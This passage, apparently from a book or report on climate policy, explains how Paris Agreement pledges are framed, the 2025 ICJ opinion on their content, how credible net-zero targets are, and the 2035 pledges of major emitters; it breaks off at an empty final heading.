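Because countries have not agreed on how to divide the carbon budget, a government preparing an NDC chooses both the size of its target and how to express it. The second choice can matter as much as the first, because the same percentage can mean a deep cut or a rise in emissions. The parties have agreed on what information should accompany a pledge. Several large emitters argued that a pledge's ambition was entirely a national matter, but the International Court of Justice disagreed in 2025.

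### Choosing a target

The simplest target is an absolute cut from a past year's emissions, which Article 4.4 recommends to developed countries. A country can instead promise a cut below a projected baseline, a forecast of its emissions without new policies. Or it can set an intensity target, a promise to emit less per unit of GDP, as China and India have done.

Suppose a country emitted 100 Mt of CO2-equivalent in 2020. Its economy grows by 3% a year, and its government forecasts emissions of 140 Mt in 2035 without new policies. The table shows three versions of a 30% cut.

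| Target for 2035 | Calculation | Emissions allowed (Mt) | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below 2020 | 100 × 0.7 | 70 | −30% |
| 30% below the projected baseline | 140 × 0.7 | 98 | −2% |
| 30% less per unit of GDP than in 2020 | 100 × 1.03¹⁵ × 0.7 | 109 | +9% |

To get down to 70 Mt, the country would have to promise a cut of 50% below the baseline or 55% per unit of GDP. A 30% cut per unit of GDP would allow 81 Mt if the economy grows 1% a year and 146 Mt if it grows 5%. This kind of target suits a government that can't predict its growth, but it means nobody knows in advance how much the country will emit. Some countries promise only that their emissions will peak by a certain year, which is even less definite, since the peak could be 110 Mt or 140 Mt.

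The base year matters too. If the same country had emitted 130 Mt in 2005, a target of 30% below 2005 would allow 91 Mt, only 9% less than in 2020. A target for a single year also doesn't set emissions in the years before it, so a country can meet the target while using more or less of the carbon budget. If emissions fell steadily from 100 Mt in 2020 to 70 Mt in 2035, they would total 1,260 Mt over the 15 years. If they stayed at 100 Mt until 2034 and then dropped to 70 Mt, they would total 1,470 Mt.

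Next, the government decides which gases and sectors to include. If 40 of the country's 100 Mt come from farming and the target covers only the other 60, a 30% cut removes just 18 Mt. Partial targets have become less common. Of the pledges in place in 2023, 94% had a numerical target and 80% covered the whole economy (Rajamani 2024, *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment*).

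Many developing countries split their pledges into an unconditional part and a conditional part, which they will carry out only if they receive finance or other support. A country might promise to limit its emissions to 85 Mt on its own and 70 Mt with help. The pledge is much more useful if the country also says how much help it needs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether donors have met the condition.

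A government can also plan to buy credits for emission cuts in other countries, under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. A country that buys 10 Mt of credits could emit 80 Mt at home and still meet a 70 Mt target. The selling country then has to add those 10 Mt back to its own emissions total, or both countries would count the same cut.

### What a government must disclose

In 2015, the parties agreed only that countries "may include, as appropriate" certain information with their pledges. At Katowice in 2018, they adopted decision 4/CMA.1, which required a longer list of information from each country's second NDC onwards. UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018) gives the list under seven headings.

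| Heading | What the country provides |
|---|---|
| Reference point | The base year or other starting point, its value and data sources, the target as a number, and the circumstances in which the country may revise the starting values |
| Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several |
| Scope | The sectors, gases and carbon stores included |
| Planning | How the government prepared the pledge, including public participation and its use of the global stocktake |
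| Assumptions and methods | How it built any baseline, how it counts forests and wood products, and whether it intends to use international credits |
| Fairness and ambition | Why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious, and how it has addressed Article 4.3 |
| Contribution to the goal | How the pledge helps to achieve the Convention's objective and the temperature goal |

Countries have to supply these items only "as applicable" to their NDC. Rajamani points out in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that a country can therefore influence what it must disclose by choosing what kind of pledge to make. A government that offers a list of policies instead of a numerical target has no baseline to explain. The treaty allows this for the least developed countries and small island states, many of which lack the data for anything more precise.

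Pledges are also hard to add up if they end in different years. Decision 6/CMA.3, adopted at Glasgow in 2021, therefore encourages countries to use common end dates of 2035, 2040 and so on. A late draft would have let countries skip the 2025 round. Climate Action Network thought this would violate the duty to submit a pledge every five years, and the final text kept the 2025 round.

Because the end dates are not compulsory, the meaning of "successive" NDCs in the treaty is still open to argument. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records three views among the committee's members. Some think each new pledge must in principle run to a later date than the last. Others think it could go further in another way, such as a deeper cut for the same year. A third group thinks it is enough to submit a new pledge every five years that takes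 account of the stocktake.

### How a pledge can deliver less than it appears to

A country with a baseline target can weaken it by forecasting high emissions. If the government in the example forecast 160 Mt instead of 140, its 30% cut would allow 112 Mt, which is 12% more than it emitted in 2020. Under decision 4/CMA.1, countries must explain how they built their baselines and "strive to avoid" overestimating emissions. But a sincere forecast of fast growth can also turn out wrong, so it is hard to show that a government has inflated one.

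Even an honest baseline can produce a target that requires nothing new. Suppose the 140 Mt forecast leaves out a coal phase-out that is already law, and existing policies would cut emissions to 90 Mt. The government could promise 98 Mt and beat its target without doing anything more. New Zealand's methane target for 2050 has the same weakness. The seven headings include no forecast of emissions under existing policies, although that would be the easiest way to expose the problem.

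An easy target also makes the next one look better. After promising 98 Mt and emitting 90 Mt, the government could pledge 88 Mt next time and present it as a further cut of 10 Mt.

Statements of fairness are the least demanding part of a pledge because each country needs only to explain why it considers its own contribution fair. Rajamani and other researchers reviewed these statements and found that governments pick the objective indicators that support the story they prefer. For instance, a government might write that it produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, which is true of most countries, including some with very high emissions per person. A statement that others could check would name a fairness principle, a start date and the resulting emissions budget in tonnes, and then compare the pledge with that budget.

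One of several ways a country can use forests to make its target easier is to leave them out of the base year but count them in the target year. Suppose its forests absorb a steady 20 Mt a year and it emits 100 Mt from everything else in the base year. If it pledges a 30% cut by 2035, it can report 70 Mt that year while still emitting 90 Mt from everything else, which is only a 10% cut. The rules require consistent methods between announcing a pledge and accounting for it, but a country that declares this approach from the start can arguably comply.

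Relying on forests is also risky because fires can release the carbon again. Countries may treat emissions from natural disturbances on managed land, along with the later regrowth, separately if they explain how. This is reasonable because governments can't control the weather, but the carbon still reaches the atmosphere.

### The arguments for national discretion

These weaknesses matter legally only if the treaty sets some standard for what a pledge contains. The main candidate is Article 4.3, under which each pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition".

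Progression is difficult to judge even in a simple case. If the country in the example raised its intensity target from a 30% cut in 2035 to a 35% cut in 2040, the target would be more ambitious as a percentage, but permitted emissions would still rise from 109 to 117 Mt, assuming growth stayed at 3%.

The United States (2024) accepted before the Court that countries must submit pledges and pursue measures in good faith to meet them, but denied that any provision sets binding criteria for what a pledge contains. It read Article 4.3 as an important but non-binding expectation, and cited the parties' failure to agree on what features a pledge should have as further evidence. It also argued that a treaty's purpose cannot override its words. In its view, governments had deliberately given up strict standards to get wide participation, so interpreting the agreement to include those standards would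 defeat the purpose of the bargain.

Kuwait joined the United States in arguing that nobody could review the content of an NDC against international standards, according to Just Security. China called nationally determined action the principal approach to climate change. A German official warned that upsetting the treaty's "careful balance" between legal and non-legal commitments could seriously endanger states' willingness to take part, according to Climate Home News' *Big emitters accused of hiding behind climate treaties in international hearing*.

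The Bahamas argued the opposite, that countries must set their pledges at a level that makes the temperature goal at least reasonably achievable, and that an improperly low pledge would breach the treaty. Kenya also argued for limits on discretion.

States also disagreed about whose pledges should be strongest. In written comments from August 2024, the United States (2024) objected to the claim that developed countries' past emissions are the main cause of today's warming. It calculated that countries outside the Convention's 1992 list of industrialised states had caused just over 54% of warming since 1850 and nearly 70% of warming since 1992. On these figures, a solution needs those countries, but they have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so they have still caused much less warming per person than the industrialised states.

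### What the Court decided

The International Court of Justice held that countries have limited discretion over their pledges. It acknowledged that Article 4.2, which requires countries to submit NDCs, does not specify what they must contain. It found standards for their content in Article 4.3 instead, ruling that the word "will" is prescriptive there.

The judges concluded from this that each new pledge must be more demanding than the last, and that its content must be capable of making "an adequate contribution" to the temperature goal, which the Court takes to be primarily 1.5°C. They added that the treaty's rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if countries could pledge whatever they liked.

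A country must also exercise due diligence, a legal standard of care, when it prepares a pledge. The Court called this standard "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat, and said that each party must do "its utmost" to put forward its highest possible ambition. The diligence required of a country depends on its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Paragraph 249 adds that all the pledges "taken together" must be capable of achieving the Paris Agreement's objectives.

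The Court stayed closer to the negotiators' intentions on carrying out pledges. It held that a country must make its best efforts to meet its target and adopt measures "reasonably capable" of meeting it, but doesn't have to guarantee that it will. The United States had argued that a country need not have policies that it expects to achieve its NDC. The Court also held that this duty applies to each country individually. Bodansky had seen the plural "Parties" as a reason to doubt that.

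The Court relied on the parties' decisions of 2021 and 2023 to decide what pledges must aim for. But the United States had argued that these decisions showed the treaty did not require pledges to be tied to temperature goals, because they linked the two only in non-binding terms.

Two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, went further in a joint declaration, writing that NDCs must address fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies in a way consistent with 1.5°C. The United States had denied that countries have any specific climate obligations on fossil fuel production.

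The collective test is the hardest part of the opinion to apply. If the pledges together allow 10 billion tonnes too much in emissions, at least some countries have presumably promised too little, but the opinion gives no formula for identifying them. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen showed that every country could follow a recognised principle of fairness and their pledges together could still miss the goal. Some overshoot is also now unavoidable, so pledges can be "capable" of achieving 1.5°C only if the goal allows overshoot.

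### Firmer duties, unchanged review

Rajamani was outside counsel for Vanuatu in the case, but she finds the Court's reading of "will" in Article 4.3 hard to defend. Article 4 uses "shall" in eleven of its nineteen paragraphs and "will" in three. The other two uses of "will" are predictions, for example that emissions "will take longer" to peak in developing countries. She would read Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation. The United States had the better textual argument on this point.

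She finds the Court more persuasive on the content of pledges, because it also relied on climate science and on the duty to prevent environmental harm, which exists outside the treaty. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also welcomed the result, because some participants had treated the Paris Agreement as worthless and others as purely voluntary.

Rajamani concludes that the opinion made the duties firmer and more precise, but that national determination still dominates the system for reviewing them. The technical experts who examine countries' reports may not judge whether an NDC is adequate. Other governments may ask how a country is implementing its pledge but not whether it promised enough. The compliance committee opened cases against 171 parties in April 2025 for failing to submit new pledges, but it has no authority over their content.

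Governments could change these rules but have shown little interest. The main decision from Belém, UNFCCC (2025), again recalls that countries are to update their pledges "in a nationally determined manner". Bansard, who leads the Earth Negotiations Bulletin team, thinks the opinion may renew efforts to turn "common but differentiated responsibilities" into practical criteria, which anyone assessing individual pledges would need.

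Germany's fear that stricter duties would drive countries away has not come true so far. The United States has left, but it gave notice in January 2025, six months before the opinion. No other party had left by the end of January 2026. A country that leaves still has some duties, because the Court held that the duty to prevent serious environmental harm binds all states.

Enforcement is more likely to come from courts than from the UN climate system. According to Just Security, the opinion allows any party, even one that has suffered no harm, to hold another responsible for breaching its main obligations to cut emissions. Judges in such a case would have to decide how much a country should have pledged, but the opinion gives them only a list of factors to weigh.

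## Linking pledges to the goal through net-zero targets

The newest pledges end in 2035, but warming will continue for as long as the world keeps adding CO2 to the air, so most governments have also set a later date for net zero, when removals would balance the emissions that remain. These net-zero targets account for most of the difference between the warming expected under current policies and the warming expected if governments did everything they have promised. Researchers doubt that countries will meet most of the targets.

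### Why warming stops at net zero

Warming from CO2 depends on the total emitted over time, so halting it requires bringing net CO2 emissions down to zero, as Rogelj explains. Smaller cuts only slow the warming. After a 90% cut, for example, CO2 would still add about 0.02°C per decade.

If a net-zero target covers only CO2, removals have to match only the remaining CO2 emissions. Global temperature then roughly levels off, as long as emissions of methane and other greenhouse gases aren't rising. A target for all greenhouse gases is harder to meet because removals also have to offset the remaining methane and nitrous oxide. Net CO2 emissions must therefore fall below zero, and the temperature slowly declines.

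If the world still emits a steady 250 million tonnes of methane a year, GWP100 counts this as 7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so reaching net zero requires removing 7 billion tonnes more CO2 than is emitted each year. But under the GWP* formula, steady methane emissions at that level add only as much warming as 2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The other 5 billion tonnes of removals cool the planet by about 0.02°C per decade. Nitrous oxide lasts more than a century, so removals that offset it do little more than hold the temperature steady.

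Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) calls for net-zero CO2 by mid-century and net zero for all greenhouse gases by the 2070s at the latest. In UNEP's benchmark scenario, temperatures peak around 2050, when CO2 emissions reach net zero, according to the summary on Desdemona Despair. If temperatures then fell by 0.02°C per decade, undoing 0.2°C of overshoot would take about 100 years unless methane also kept falling. For this reason, WRI's *Statement* (2026) on UNEP's overshoot report describes net zero as a step towards net-negative emissions.

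### From a global balance to national dates

Under Article 4.1, the parties "aim" to achieve this balance at some point in the second half of the century, which is a fifty-year window. The balance covers all greenhouse gases and applies to the world as a whole. The article sets no net-zero target for any particular country.

In 2018, the IPCC reported that pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C reach net-zero CO2 around 2050. In 2019, Britain became the first major economy to set a net-zero target, according to Dunne (2026), in *Factcheck*. China followed in 2020, and India, Saudi Arabia and Russia in 2021. At Glasgow that year, the parties urged one another to prepare strategies for reaching net zero "by or around mid-century". IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* reports that the share of global emissions covered by net-zero pledges rose from zero in 2015 to about 70%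 in 2025.

Net zero is appealing partly because every country ends up at the same number, but countries still disagree about how soon each should fairly get there. China's target is for 2060 and India's for 2070. If both cut their fossil CO2 in a straight line from today's level, together they would still emit about 5 billion tonnes in 2050. For the world to reach net zero that year, the other countries would have to remove about 5 billion tonnes more than they emit. India's emissions are likely to rise before they fall, which would make the figure larger. Article 4.1 says that the balance should rest on equity, but it doesn't specify which countries should go below zero so that others can take longer.

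### Strategies, laws and announcements

The treaty's own instrument for distant targets is the long-term strategy. Under Article 4.19, all parties "should strive" to prepare and submit one, which is a recommendation with no deadline. According to the UNFCCC's draft COP31 decision, 81 parties had submitted a strategy and 167 had submitted a new NDC by 18 November 2026.

Most net-zero targets exist outside the treaty, in national laws, policy documents and speeches. Dunne cites the Net Zero Tracker, a research consortium, which counted 140 of 198 countries with a target as of May 2026, covering about 74% of global emissions. Of the 140 countries, 34 had put the target into law, 63 had put it into a policy document, 16 had made a pledge, 23 had only a proposal, and four said they had already reached net zero. Without the proposals, the total falls to 117.

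Even the number of countries with a net-zero target in law depends on how one counts. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026), which uses the same tracker's data, lists 39, or 54 counting the EU members that the European Climate Law binds.

The targets also differ in content. Our World in Data's *Status of net-zero carbon emissions targets* (2026) notes that some cover all greenhouse gases and others only CO2, and that countries treat international aviation and carbon offsets differently. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), found that uncertainty about which gases the targets cover changes projected warming by no more than 0.1°C.

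### Same date, different warming

A net-zero date, like a target for a single year, doesn't set the emissions in the years before it. The table compares four paths for global CO2, all starting from 43.3 billion tonnes a year in January 2026. The warming figures use the central TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

| Path | Total emitted before net zero (billion tonnes) | Further warming from CO2 |
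|---|---|---|
| Halve by 2035, then a straight line to zero in 2050 | 455 | 0.20°C |
| Straight line to zero in 2050 | 520 | 0.23°C |
| Flat until 2040, then a straight line to zero in 2050 | 823 | 0.37°C |
| Straight line to zero in 2064 | 823 | 0.37°C |

On the straight-line path to zero in 2050, emissions total about 520 billion tonnes, which is half of 43.3 billion tonnes a year multiplied by 24 years. On the delayed path, they total 823 billion tonnes, with 606 billion in the first 14 years and 217 billion in the last ten. That is 303 billion tonnes more, though both paths reach zero in 2050. The straight-line total slightly exceeds the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. The delayed total uses nearly all of the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C.

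A government that promises net zero by 2050 but waits until 2040 to start cutting would emit as much in total as one that starts now and reaches net zero in 2064, although the 2050 promise sounds much better. Delay is also harder, because global emissions would have to fall by 4.3 billion tonnes every year in the 2040s instead of 1.8 billion a year from now on. Making up for the delay afterwards would take about 300 billion tonnes of removals, nearly as much as UNEP's benchmark scenario already requires this century.

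### How much rests on distant promises

Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies. If governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035, the figure would be 2.6°C. Adding the long-term targets that are binding or that countries have formally submitted lowers it to 2.1°C, and adding every announcement lowers it to 1.9°C. About 0.7°C of the total 0.8°C reduction comes from promises for after 2035.

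UNEP's 2026 figures, as Rogelj reports them, show a similar drop, from 2.8°C under current policies to 2.1°C if countries achieve all their pledges and net-zero targets. He writes that the outlook has worsened since the previous year, mainly because of policy rollbacks in the United States.

Between the Tracker's two latest updates, in 2025 and 2026, its warming projection based on binding and submitted targets fell from 2.2°C to 2.1°C, while its projection based on current policies rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C. The rise came mostly from revised data, so it isn't evidence that governments weakened their policies that year. But the current-policy projection was also 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, so five years of new promises have hardly changed it.

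### Grading the promises

Analysts used to report one projection that took every promise at face value and another that ignored them all. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues filled in the middle by grading each country's net-zero target on three points:

- whether the target is legally binding
- whether the country has a credible plan for carrying it out
- whether existing policies will reduce emissions over the next decade

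The researchers rated their confidence in each target as higher, lower or much lower. The EU's target received the higher rating because it was binding, had a credible plan behind it and came with projected 2030 emissions below 2020 levels, all of which the rating required. About 90% of the targets were rated lower or much lower. The researchers then calculated how much the world would warm if countries kept only some of their promises.

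| What countries carry out | Central estimate of warming this century |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The same, plus lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| The same, plus much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| All NDCs and all net-zero targets | 1.7°C at the peak |

The net-zero targets together lower the estimate by 0.7°C, but the credible ones account for only 0.2°C of that. This 0.2°C is small next to the uncertainty. The estimates in the first two rows both range from 1.7°C to 3.0°C, depending on how emissions develop after 2030, and other models gave results 0.3–0.4°C higher. Each estimate also assumes that countries either meet a target in full or make no extra effort towards it, but a country that reached net zero ten years late would still prevent much of the warming that meeting its target on time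 would prevent.

The doubts have since proved reasonable in the case of the United States. Bloomberg's *Most Nations Aiming For Net-Zero Emissions Fail To Meet Targets* (2023) placed the United States and China in the "lower" group. The Trump administration later abandoned the American target, and Climate Action Tracker calculates that removing it, along with the country's NDC, added 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

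Putting a target in law gives it some protection against a change of government, but not enough. Canada had a legal target in 2023, but the Tracker now names it, along with the United States and New Zealand, as rolling back climate action at "a staggering level". The near-term emissions test is probably the most informative of the three, because it distinguishes a country on the straight-line path from one that is delaying cuts until 2040.

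That test can be hard on poorer countries, though. Bloomberg listed India among the laggards, but Article 4.1 recognises that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. Even if a low rating correctly predicts that a country will miss its date, it doesn't necessarily show that the country is doing less than its fair share.

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) checks targets for interim milestones, coverage of all emissions, transparency about carbon credits and regular progress reports. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*, a summary of UNEP's 2025 findings, reports that few G20 members were on a clear path to their net-zero targets. With existing policies, nine were off track or uncertain to meet even their 2030 pledges.

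### Whether the targets help or delay

Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues defend net-zero targets despite giving most of them poor grades. They argue that a target naturally comes before the policies that achieve it, and that promising only what is already certain adds no ambition. A distant target date also affects decisions governments must make now. A gas power station that opens in 2030 could still be running in 2060, so a government with a 2050 target has to consider whether to build it. Rogelj told Bloomberg that countries need to plan today for "the hard steps in the long run".

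A target in law can also give courts and opposition parties something to enforce. It can help ministries work towards the same goal, since transport and farming officials can no longer assume that another sector will make the cuts.

The case against net-zero targets is that a politician risks almost nothing by announcing a date 25 years away. Later governments will have to close the coal plants, and they can change the date. A net target also makes it easier to delay cuts, because a government can assume that future removals will cover whatever it fails to cut, use generous forest accounting or buy offsets abroad. Climate Action Tracker, which counts long-term targets in its projections, warns that these targets could become "empty promises" without credible policies.

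Most large emitters announced their net-zero targets in 2020 and 2021, and the Tracker's projection of warming under current policies has barely changed since. This partly supports the critics, but it doesn't prove that the targets caused the delay, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. It is still a strong reason not to treat the 1.9°C projection as a forecast.

A net-zero date is much more useful when a government also commits to milestones along the way, because these limit how much of the cut it can put off. On a straight-line path to net zero in 2050, emissions would be about 38% below today's level by the start of 2035 and 58% below by 2040. UNEP's benchmark is a 69% cut in all greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2040. A government whose 2035 target allows emissions to stay flat can still promise net zero in 2050, but it would have only 15 years to make the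 entire cut.

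## The pledges for 2035

The pledges due in 2025 were the third round under the Paris Agreement and the first since the 2023 global stocktake, which found that the parties were not on track to meet the agreement's goals. The round therefore tested whether a collective review would lead governments to promise more. Most parties submitted a pledge, but few did so on time, and several of the largest emitters promised smaller emissions cuts than their existing policies were likely to deliver. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker judged that the round had not meaningfully improved the outlook for warming.

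### Late submissions

Only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline of 10 February 2025.

| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 | – |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | About 69% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 71% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | – |

The September figures come from WRI's *UN Report Finds Country Climate Commitments Falling Short* (2025), those for November 2025 from Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025), and those for August from Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). By the final count, from the UNFCCC's draft decision for COP31, 27 parties have no new pledge.

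The share of global emissions covered by 2035 pledges more than doubled in autumn 2025, mostly because China and the EU submitted theirs in early November. The share then hardly changed, even though India submitted its pledge in April 2026, probably because the UN had stopped counting the United States.

The deadline falls nine months before the annual conference so that the UN has time to add up the pledges. Muser Press reports that so many pledges were missing in 2025 that the UN had to model them instead. Governments went to Belém that November with only a rough idea of what they had collectively promised.

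Few governments used the round to strengthen their 2030 targets. About 15 parties updated theirs, but these parties produce only about 1% of global emissions, according to *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026) by Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues at PBL, a Dutch government research agency. Carbon Brief reported that UNEP's 2025 report found no G20 member had strengthened its 2030 target.

### What the largest emitters promised

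All the 2035 targets below are for absolute emissions except India's, which is for emissions per unit of GDP. "Weaker" in the last column means current policies would probably bring emissions below the target.

| Party | Target for 2035 | Earlier target for 2030 | Compared with current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7–10% below peak, with no peak year given | CO2 to peak before 2030, and CO2 per unit of GDP over 65% below 2005 | Weaker |
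| United States (until January 2026) | 61–66% below 2005 | 50–52% below 2005 | Much stronger |
| EU | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 | 55% below 1990 | About the same |
| India | 47% below 2005, per unit of GDP | 45% below 2005, per unit of GDP | Weaker |
| Russia | 33–35% below 1990 | 30% below 1990 | Weaker |
| Japan | 60% below 2013 | 46% below 2013 | About the same |
| Brazil | 59–67% below 2005 | 53% below 2005 | Much stronger |
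| United Kingdom | At least 81% below 1990 | 68% below 1990 | Stronger |
| Canada | 45–50% below 2005 | 40–45% below 2005 | Stronger |

Most of the comparisons with current policies come from Hooijschuur and colleagues, who warn that projections of current policies are uncertain. The comparison for the United States comes from GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). For Britain and Canada, the table uses UNEP's finding that both are likely to miss their pledges.

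On paper, nearly every party in the table made a stronger pledge than its last one, as the ratchet requires. Canada is the doubtful case, because a 45% cut would meet both its old target and its new one, which is due five years later.

India raised its target for cutting emissions per unit of GDP from 45% by 2030 to 47% by 2035, which would require a reduction of about 0.7% a year over those five years. The reduction averaged about 2.9% a year between 2005 and 2020, based on the 36% fall reported in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves India's Nationally Determined Contribution (2031-2035)*. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026) projects that current policies will achieve a cut of 54–60% by 2035. It calculates that the pledge would let India's total emissions rise to 6.3 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about 64% above their 2023 level.

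Whether that is too much depends on how the assessment defines fairness. The Tracker puts India's fair share for 1.5°C at 3.5 billion tonnes. But Brophy, writing for the financial data company LSEG, estimates that the pledge corresponds to 1.7°C of warming, partly because India emits little per person.

Hooijschuur and colleagues compared the pledges of fourteen G20 members with the cheapest global pathways and with three fairness formulas, and found the same kind of disagreement. Every pledge except Russia's met at least one fairness-based share of the cuts needed for a likely chance of staying below 2°C. Only five pledges met any of the shares for 1.5°C. The EU and Britain did so under the cheapest pathways and under gradual convergence to equal emissions per person, while China, India and Türkiye did so under a formula that counts past emissions. No pledge met the 1.5°C share based on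 ability to pay.

Almost every large emitter can therefore defend its pledge by some recognised standard, although the pledges together fall well short of what either temperature limit requires. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen modelled this outcome in 2018 by letting each country choose its own standard.

### China's first absolute target

In September 2025, President Xi Jinping told a UN summit by video that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, "striving to do better". China's earlier targets had mostly limited emissions per unit of GDP. The new one covers all sectors and all greenhouse gases, and for the first time requires total emissions to fall.

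The pledge doesn't specify the peak level from which emissions would be cut. Experts quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) took the missing base year as a sign that officials weren't yet convinced emissions had peaked. The think tank E3G warned that the omission could give local authorities a "free pass" to increase emissions until 2030. A higher peak could outweigh a deeper cut. If emissions peaked at 15.5 billion tonnes, a 10% cut would leave almost 14 billion, whereas a 7% cut from a peak of 14.5 billion would leave 13.5 billion.

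Critics mainly object that the target is too low. Several experts had told Carbon Brief that China needed to cut emissions by at least 30% from 2023 levels to contribute to the 1.5°C goal. CREA, a Finland-based research group, argued in *China's clean energy trends could cut emissions by 30% in 2035* that China could achieve this by keeping up its recent pace of clean energy growth. The pledge's energy targets could be met at a much slower pace. To reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2035, China needs to add about 200 gigawatts a year, but it added 360 in 2024. It also promised to get 30% of its energy from non-fossil sources, while a research institute at the state oil company Sinopec forecast 36%.

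The defence of China's pledge is that its officials treat a target as a minimum. Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief in 2021 that policymakers set targets they are "definitely certain" of meeting. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University called a 30% cut "extreme" given the uncertainty about China's development. Researchers at a centre under the environment ministry pointed out that industrialised countries' emissions had levelled off for some time before falling.

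Some outside analysts also doubt that the recent boom in renewables can continue. David Fishman, a consultant at the Lantau Group, thinks new electricity pricing rules have weakened developers' incentives so much that China is unlikely to add 200 gigawatts in a single year again.

China's record partly supports the defence. It passed its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity six years early, but it is behind on its 2030 target for carbon intensity, so it doesn't always over-deliver.

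Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) estimates that China's pledge would put emissions 5–10% below their 2024 level in 2035, while current policies would put them 4–24% below. The pledge would therefore require extra effort only if existing policies delivered cuts near the low end of their range. It could help guard against a slowdown, but it gives China little reason to do more. This is hard to reconcile with China's description of the pledge as its "maximum possible effort".

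China's caution is also slightly surprising because the Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target. A government that expected no consequences could promise a 30% cut and miss it. If Wang is right, Chinese officials care a good deal about missing a public target, so concern for their reputation affects what they promise. But that concern may lead them to choose easier targets as well as to keep their promises.

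### The EU's range

The EU struggled to get its 27 governments to agree on a number. Denmark, which was chairing ministers' meetings, hoped they would first settle a target for 2040 and derive the 2035 target from it. After a day and a night of talks, they agreed on the 2040 target on the morning of 5 November 2025, five days before the Belém conference opened, according to Agence Europe's *After lengthy negotiations, EU Council adopts 2040 target*.

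But the EU's 2035 pledge remained a range, 66.25–72.5% below 1990 levels. WRI's *EU Environment Ministers Back 2040 Emission Goal* (2025) notes that this was the same range as in an earlier "statement of intent". The lower end is the cut the EU would reach in 2035 on a straight line from its 2030 target of 55% to net zero in 2050. The upper end is on a straight line from the same 2030 target to a 90% cut in 2040.

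Ministers had just agreed on 90% for 2040, so the second line was the obvious one to follow. Keeping the range allows the EU to emit up to 23% more in 2035 than the stronger figure would. If the EU cut only 66.25% by 2035, it would have to cut another 23.75 percentage points in the next five years to reach 90%, more than twice the 11.25 points it would have cut in the previous five. The range isn't legally binding, as JURIST's *EU ministers strike deal on binding 2040 emissions target* (2025) points out, but the 2040 target is.

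To get agreement on the 2040 target, ministers allowed international credits to count for up to five percentage points of the 90% cut. Gupte and Baratti (2025) reported for S&P Global that the European Commission had proposed a limit of three. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *2040 climate target* explains that the EU can use credits towards the target from 2036, after a pilot period in 2031–2035. Ministers also delayed a new carbon market until 2028 and added review clauses, one linked to how much CO2 Europe's land absorbs, according to Carbon Gap's *2040 target*.

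If the EU used all five percentage points of credits, its own emissions in 2040 would be 15% of their 1990 level instead of 10%, which is 50% higher. Global emissions would be no higher if every credit stood for a real cut that would not otherwise have happened.

Because the EU has already used more than its share of the carbon budget under most formulas, one can reasonably argue that fairness requires it to pay for cuts abroad in addition to making the deepest possible cuts at home. These credits instead replace some of the cuts at home. The European Parliament largely accepted the ministers' position on 13 November, and the 2040 target became law in March 2026 (Linklaters, *EU*, 2026).

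### The American pledge and withdrawal

The United States submitted its pledge in December 2024, well before the deadline, promising to cut emissions 61–66% from 2005 levels. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election in November, and in January 2025 he gave notice of withdrawal from the agreement. The pledge lapsed when the withdrawal took effect a year later.

GreentechLead reports that the American and Brazilian pledges went further beyond current policies than any others in the G20. The American withdrawal therefore removed one of the two largest contributions to this round of pledges. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the withdrawal would add about 2 billion tonnes to the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the temperature goal requires.

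The withdrawal widened the gap by 2 billion tonnes because the UN stopped counting the American pledge, not because emissions rose by that amount. Policy reversals in the United States had a more direct effect. Over one year, UNEP raised its forecast of American emissions in 2030 by 1 billion tonnes, mainly because of these reversals.

The case shows how little a pledge can bind a later government. A country can leave on a year's notice, and the treaty sets no penalty for leaving, though other countries may impose their own. China said in its pledge that countries undermining climate cooperation "must bear responsibility", but didn't say how. Carbon Brief took this to be an oblique reference to the United States.

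It is much less clear that penalties would have kept the United States in. A country can avoid a penalty for missing a target by leaving before the target year, and the Kyoto Protocol's compliance system did not apply to the United States, which never ratified the treaty. Penalties might have worked if they had also applied to countries outside the agreement, for example through tariffs, but the United States is very unlikely to have helped write such a treaty.

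A better test of the Paris design is whether other countries followed the United States out. Most carried on, and more than 150 parties submitted pledges after Trump gave notice of withdrawal. This is good evidence that participation doesn't depend on the United States, but it doesn't show whether those governments would have promised more if the United States had stayed.

### What explains the results

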